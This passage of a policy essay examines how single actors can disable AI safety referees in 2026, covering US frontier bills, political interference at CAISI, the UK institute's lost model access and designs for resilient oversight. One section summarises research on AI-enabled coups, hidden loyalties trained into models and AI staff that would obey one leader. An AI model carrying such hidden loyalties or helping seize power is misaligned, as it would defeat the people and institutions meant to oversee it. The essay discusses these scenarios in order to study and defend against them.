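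Progress was slow because the 269-page draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Its sponsors split it into 11 bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bills on research and technology cleared the Science Committee, and the frontier rules became the FRONTIER Act, which went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

The July bill narrowed the preemption. It would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, but states would have kept their rules on the use of AI and the protection of minors. Rep. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets, and its summary mentions no expiry date. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, quoted by Capitol Releases, praised the bill but asked that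 state laws survive until the federal replacements are ready. Developers would have had a year to publish their safety plans, so if preemption had begun at once, California could have lost its law before developers had to publish plans under the federal one.

On 19 November Trahan released the summary of a new version that would replace this with floor preemption. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors, Lau and colleagues report, citing Politico. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

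He had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December, but the sponsors were still rewriting the bill at the start of December. Like the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the bill expires with this Congress on 3 January unless it passes first. In the next Congress, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a floor in the House, but senators usually need 60 votes to end debate on a bill. Overriding a presidential veto would take about 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

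## When one actor controls the referee and the routes for challenging it

Nearly every route described so far depends on somebody who can block it. A president can dismiss an inspector general, and a developer can refuse to give a second evaluator its model. If one actor can obstruct both the referee and the bodies that might correct it, the referee is under concentrated control. The actor can do this without abolishing anything, by dismissing people, leaving seats empty, cutting budgets, classifying findings, withholding models, choosing which models get tested, punishing people who complain, or ignoring a ruling. Because the routes still exist in law, outsiders may take a long time to notice that they no longer work.

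### Eight months at CAISI

Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lasted less than a week as head of CAISI in April 2026. The Washington Post reported that the White House had him removed after realising that he used to work for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The Commerce Department said it chose somebody else while Burns was still onboarding, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Burns would have had a conflict of interest in judging Anthropic's models, but Commerce could have kept him out of those evaluations. Anyone who took the job after him had reason to think they could lose it over a link to the wrong company.

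His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the administration didn't say why. Since then, the head of CAISI's parent agency has been CAISI's acting director.

The White House took over parts of CAISI's work. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. They also made it take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI, according to a Wall Street Journal story reprinted in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The Associated Press found in November that CAISI still wasn't publishing. In July, the White House left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, a new programme for coordinating reports of software weaknesses, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just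 Three Months*. In October, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The White House fired Cairncross in November, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say*.

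The administration says that poor coordination with the Commerce Department made the October move necessary. Some people outside government hope that working closer to the president will bring CAISI the extra money it needs. CAISI has continued to test models, perhaps very well, but outsiders can't tell because only the developers and those officials who answer to the president see its results.

Whoever controls a tester can also choose which models the public hears about. In 2024, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute, it published the results of tests it ran with Britain on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. More recently it has published assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, but very little about how it tests any model. The NSA director's choice of covered models is also hard to check. Hickok (2026) writes in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps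 in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives the GAO no role. Congress might never find out if the NSA director left a favoured company's model off the list.

### The model that Britain couldn't test

The UK AI Security Institute has no legal right to test models. In June a minister told the House of Lords that it was one of only a handful of organisations to get Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 at the start of September, the institute didn't get it, as its director, Henry de Zoete, admitted in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Later that month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute might not get other models either.

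The reason came out through the press. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official said the White House wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. That could justify a short delay, since a model that finds holes in software will find them in American software too. But the request had no published deadline, and the institute couldn't appeal against it because it was addressed to the companies. The cut-off wasn't complete, because the institute had tested OpenAI's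 GPT-6 Astra before its release.

On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again be able to test the latest models before release. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that it was already evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the reversal to Narayan's lobbying. Narayan also credited a recent summit with King Charles, where ministers and technology executives had talked. When reporters asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit.

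Diplomacy corrected this mistake, if it was one, in about six weeks, much faster than a court would have. But it left the institute with no more rights than it had in August, and the White House could make the same request about the next model.

### Empty seats

The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body used to hear appeals against rulings in trade disputes. It had seven seats and needed three members to hear a case, and countries could fill a seat only if none of them objected. From 2017 the United States blocked every appointment. American officials complained that the body missed its 90-day deadline and created obligations that countries had never agreed to, and some other governments shared those complaints. In December 2019 the body was down to one member, and since November 2020 it has had none.

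A country that loses a World Trade Organization case can now appeal to a body that can't hear it, which stops the ruling from taking effect. Indonesia did this in 2022 after the EU won a case over its ban on exporting nickel ore.

In 2020 the EU, China, Canada and others set up a substitute, in which arbitrators from a pool of ten hear appeals between the countries that have joined. More than 50 of the WTO's 166 members now belong, counting each EU country. The arbitrators decided their first appeal in 2022 and another in 2025. The United States, which blocked appointments to the original appeals body, hasn't joined, so other countries can't use the substitute against it.

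The WTO's first-stage panels still work because no single country can stop them under the rules. If the two sides can't agree on a panel's members within 20 days, either can ask the director-general to choose them.

Seats on an appeals board can also stay empty without anybody planning it. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears whistleblowers' appeals in the American civil service, had too few members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022. About 3,800 cases piled up while presidents and senators put off filling the seats.

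### Dismissed watchdogs

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside federal departments. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law, but she didn't reinstate them, because he could have given the notice and dismissed them again a month later.

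In the same month Trump dismissed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews surveillance programmes. That left one member, and the board needs three to act formally. In 2023 its majority had recommended requiring court approval for FBI searches for Americans' messages under Section 702, an issue Congress was still debating this year. In May 2025 a judge ordered two of the dismissed members reinstated, but an appeals court suspended the order and they didn't return.

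Some of these disputes were about what a statute said, but *Trump v. Slaughter* was about whether Congress could limit the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission. The law allowed presidents to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025, Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners because they didn't fit his priorities. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Constitution lets him do so despite the statute, and it overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected commissioners.

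Chief Justice John Roberts argued that this makes government easier to correct. Voters can blame one president for a bad decision but can't remove a commissioner, and he thought agencies free of the president usually end up deferring to Congress. The argument has some force for decisions voters can see, but it is much weaker for a classified test of a model, and presidential elections come only every four years. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried that the president now also controls the agencies' powers to write rules and judge cases. Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the ruling "egregiously wrong" in her dissent, which Bomboy (2026) summarizes in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

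The ruling has limits. The same day, the court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook stay on the Federal Reserve's board while her lawsuit continues, because the government hadn't given her a proper chance to answer the accusations against her. Roberts also left room for bodies that only investigate and inform Congress. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) gives agencies in the legislative branch as an example.

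Congress can't create an AI safety commission that both enforces the law and has members the president can't dismiss. It could still give the testing to an office of its own, like the GAO, whose head serves a 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress. Such an office could publish its results, but it couldn't order a recall. An executive agency would have to do that, and its head could ignore the results, though the public would know.

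### Money, reprisals and ignored rulings

Cutting off money can close several routes at once. In October 2025 the White House budget office stopped funding the council that runs shared services for inspectors general, and many of their websites went offline, including pages where whistleblowers could file reports. The office released some of the money weeks later, after Republican senators objected.

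Reprisals also deter people who haven't been punished. In 2025 Trump issued orders against law firms that had represented his opponents or employed people he disliked, threatening their access to government buildings and their clients' federal contracts. Four firms sued, and all four won in the trial courts. Nine others made deals with him and promised about $940 million in free legal work. Anyone planning to challenge a federal decision on an AI model now has to consider whether a law firm will take the case. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic may similarly deter other developers. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, no other AI company, including Chinese ones, had faced anything equivalent.

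An actor who loses in court can also refuse to comply. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary's treatment of asylum seekers broke EU law. Hungary carried on, so in 2024 the court ordered it to pay €200 million plus €1 million for each day of delay. When Hungary didn't pay, the Commission deducted the money from Hungary's EU funds. It could do this only because Hungary didn't control those funds. No outsider could collect a fine from the Commission or the White House this way.

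### What a company can switch off

A developer usually controls the evidence because it controls the model. Under voluntary agreements, CAISI even receives versions with weaker safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. But a company that dislikes a finding can, without cancelling its agreement, send the next model a week before release, too late to test it properly.

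In 2021, Facebook openly withdrew access from researchers at New York University who had asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded which political advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook closed the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to its advertising archive, and said that its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required this. An official at the commission replied publicly that the settlement did not require it, but Facebook kept the accounts closed.

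Evaluators may also rely on developers for their own tools, which is a newer weakness. METR, for example, can use developers' models to grade its tests because developers give it the models for free. A developer could also end that access, or supply a model that grades the developer's other models too leniently. Nobody has reported this happening, and using graders from several companies would reduce the risk.

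Inside a company, the people who could stop a release depend on whoever elects the board. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes but far less of the stock, so no other shareholder can overrule him. At OpenAI, a non-profit board had full legal authority over the business and used it to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. They may have been wrong about him, but a company's safety board can have legal authority that it can't use without destroying the company. Since a restructuring in October 2025, a foundation that owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI has appointed the directors, and a safety committee can halt releases. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a similar role, though the company said in 2023 that a large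 enough majority of shareholders could change it.

### Staff who might refuse

An actor who wants to suppress a test result needs other people to do it. In October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the third in line carried out the order. The prosecutor lost his job, but the public learned from the refusals that something was wrong. A new prosecutor got the White House tapes the next summer, and Nixon resigned.

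*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, argues that AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders have always needed soldiers and officials, some of whom refuse illegal orders, but AI systems that can do their work might be loyal to one person. The paper also warns that somebody could train a hidden loyalty into a model that many institutions use, and that a small group could keep the strongest models for itself. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower process that involves no plot. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need citizens' work and taxes, and they may listen less as AI supplies both.

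Both papers describe possible future cases, and nothing like them has happened. But the effect on a testing office can be estimated. Suppose an office has 40 testers, its head wants to hide a result, and each tester has a 5% chance of refusing or telling somebody. The chance that at least one does so is 87%. If AI has cut the staff to five, it is 23%. Forty copies of one model don't make up the difference, because they will probably all respond to an order to hide the result in the same way. People's refusals aren't fully independent either, since colleagues talk, so the real gap is smaller than these figures suggest.

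AI staff could also refuse more reliably than people. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, asks Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, including by Anthropic. It compares this to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation such seizures used to need. If that training works, every copy will refuse. But the employer can switch to a model that won't refuse, and when the courts disagreed over Anthropic's exclusion, one issue was whether a government may treat a supplier's built-in refusals as a security risk. An office that uses AI should therefore keep enough human staff to read the raw results, and should let any of them report outside the office.

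### Removing one actor at a time

A reviewer can check how exposed a system is by listing every route by which somebody could find a wrong verdict and, next to each one, everybody who could switch it off. Switching off a route means keeping it from reaching a finding for at least a year without anybody else's agreement. The reviewer then assumes that one actor switches off every route it can, and counts the routes left. The reviewer repeats the count for each of the other actors, and for pairs that might act together.

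The table applies the test to a frontier model that an American company sells in both the United States and the EU.

| Route | Who can switch it off | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | |
| New test by CAISSI | President, Congress, developer | Nothing directly, since it advises officials |
| Inspector general | President, Congress | Nothing directly, since it recommends |
| Congressional inquiry | President, Congress | The law, if a bill passes |
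| Federal court | President and Congress together | The ruling, if somebody has standing |
| California's enforcement of SB 53 | California, or President and Congress together | Penalties for breaking that law |
| Private evaluator such as METR | Developer | Nothing directly, but it can publish |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Sale of the model in the EU |
| **European Union** | | |
| New test by the AI Office, or an alert from its scientific panel | European Commission | Sale of the model in the EU |
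| European Parliament inquiry | Parliament, European Commission | The law, if the Commission proposes a change |
| EU courts | Nobody alone | The ruling, if somebody has standing |
| European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU bodies | Nobody alone | Nothing directly, since the office recommends |
| National product-safety authority | Its government, European Commission | Sale of a product built on the model |
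| Private evaluator such as METR | Developer | Nothing directly, but it can publish |
| UK AI Security Institute | Developer, US president, British government | Nothing directly, since it advises |

A president can stall a congressional inquiry by withholding documents, as in the McGahn case, and Congress can weaken an agency by refusing it money. The Commission can overrule a national authority that restricts a product. The US president is listed next to the British institute because the June export order cut the institute off. A similar order could stop an American developer from giving the Commission's testers special access, but the Commission could respond by keeping the model off the European market.

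| Who uses every switch | US routes left, out of 7 | EU routes left, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The executive (president or European Commission) | 4 | 4 |
| The legislature (Congress or European Parliament) | 4 | 6 |
| The developer | 5 | 5 |
| The executive and the developer | 3 | 2 |
| The executive and the legislature | 2 | 4 |

These counts overstate the protection that remains, because only some of the surviving routes can fix any given mistake. If the president wrongly blocks a safe model, four American routes survive, but only the federal court can lift the block, and it can hardly review a block made under the export-control law. If he instead chooses to ignore a dangerous model, the AI Office could take it off the European market and California could seek penalties if the developer broke SB 53, but probably nobody could get it off the American market quickly.

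The EU has a similar weakness. If the Commission wrongly blocks a model, the developer can go to court. If it decides to ignore a danger, the Ombudsman can criticise it and METR can publish, but nobody outside the Commission can do anything binding about the model, because outsiders rarely have standing to sue. The Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, but it is unlikely to do that over one model.

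The test doesn't estimate how likely an actor is to turn hostile. It treats Congress as one actor, although a party that controls only one chamber can hold hearings but can't pass a law. It also gives two routes a full point each even if they rely on the same evidence. A designer should run the test again after every change in the law, because a change can create a new way to shut down a route without anyone noticing.

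### Designs that are harder to switch off

The traditional remedy is to split appointments between parties or branches, but *Slaughter* has weakened it in Washington. A rule that no more than three of the Federal Trade Commission's five members may come from one party doesn't help much if the president can dismiss the other two, and fixed terms have the same problem. Split appointments and fixed terms still work where the law restricts dismissal, as it does for EU judges, and American states can protect their officials under their own constitutions. If every side can veto appointments, one side can keep seats empty, so the rules also need a default for when no one is appointed. EU judges stay in office until their successors arrive. An AI appeals board could do the same, or let a chief judge fill any seat that has been empty for 60 days.

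Funding set in advance protects an agency from the legislature more than from its own head. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. A levy to pay evaluators would be harder to refuse if the law fixed the formula. Congress has been considering a more modest step for CAISI. In June a House committee approved a bill to give the centre a basis in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make it harder for a Commerce Secretary to close the centre, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year, and the president could still dismiss the director.

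A legal right of access would have prevented most of Britain's trouble in September only if American law had granted it, because an American company will obey its own government first. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make developers give the NSA their strongest models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the review would last 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, and that release would generally depend on following the NSA's recommendations. The bill would move control over access from the developers to a single agency whose director serves the president. It could also grant access to a second tester, preferably one that reports to Congress.

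Under the bill, the developer may release the model if the NSA misses its deadline. This stops officials from blocking a model by doing nothing, but it also lets them approve a dangerous one by doing nothing, and a president could get every model through by moving the testers to other work. As with sunset clauses, the duty to test shouldn't lapse even where a power to restrict can. A better rule would pass an unfinished review to another body, with a short deadline, before the model could go on sale.

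Copies of the record have to be somewhere the referee's boss can't reach. The invented notice for Heron 3 leaves a sealed copy with the national archive, but that may not be safe enough, since Trump dismissed the Archivist of the United States in February 2025. A referee could encrypt the file, give copies to several institutions and split the key among five holders, so that any three of them together can open it. One dishonest holder couldn't leak the file, and an actor would have to disable three holders to keep it shut. The referee should also publish a digital fingerprint of the file, along with the model's, on the day of the decision. This costs very little, and a private evaluator could start now.

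State and foreign referees are the hardest for one government to disable, provided they have powers of their own. The British institute had none and lost access to a model because of one request. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses it access, so an American official would have to fight a trade dispute to get the same result. American states also elect their own governments. From January, 30 of the 50 governors will be Democrats, according to Lau and colleagues, so many states will have a reason to examine what a Republican administration allows, and Republican states will have the same reason under a Democratic president. Preemption would remove much of this protection, which is another argument for a federal floor. The WTO's substitute suggests that referees in several countries could also agree in advance to share test results if one of them loses access, though a developer's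 contract may forbid it.

### When several referees are worse than one

These checks have drawbacks. Frontier developers have more money and more experts than any referee, and a referee that has to answer to six other bodies may spend its time on those bodies instead of the developers. Roberts quotes Alexander Hamilton's argument that splitting executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". If five agencies each examine part of a model, each can assume that another has checked the dangerous part.

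The problem is worst when a company can choose its referee. Before the financial crisis, American banks could do this by changing their legal form, which let them move from one federal supervisor to another. In March 2007 Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Countrywide nearly collapsed within months, and Congress later abolished the office. AI developers could also choose their referee if a certificate from any one of several IVOs or states let them sell everywhere.

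The objection to dividing authority among rival agencies also holds in an emergency. If a model is helping somebody attack a power grid, one official must be able to stop it the same day, and a committee of agencies would be too slow. The objection also holds for small countries, which can't find enough experts to staff one institute, let alone three.

The case for a single referee is much weaker against bodies that can inspect but can't block. A second tester with access to the same model, an auditor with a copy of the file, or a state that requires incident reports doesn't take any power from the referee. Such bodies can even strengthen the referee against a developer, since a company that has misled one of them has to worry about the others. It makes sense for one referee to act on a verdict while several other bodies see the evidence and a court can overrule the referee. Developers will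 complain, sometimes rightly, about answering the same questions several times. Common forms and a single secure place for testers to work would remove much of that repetition.
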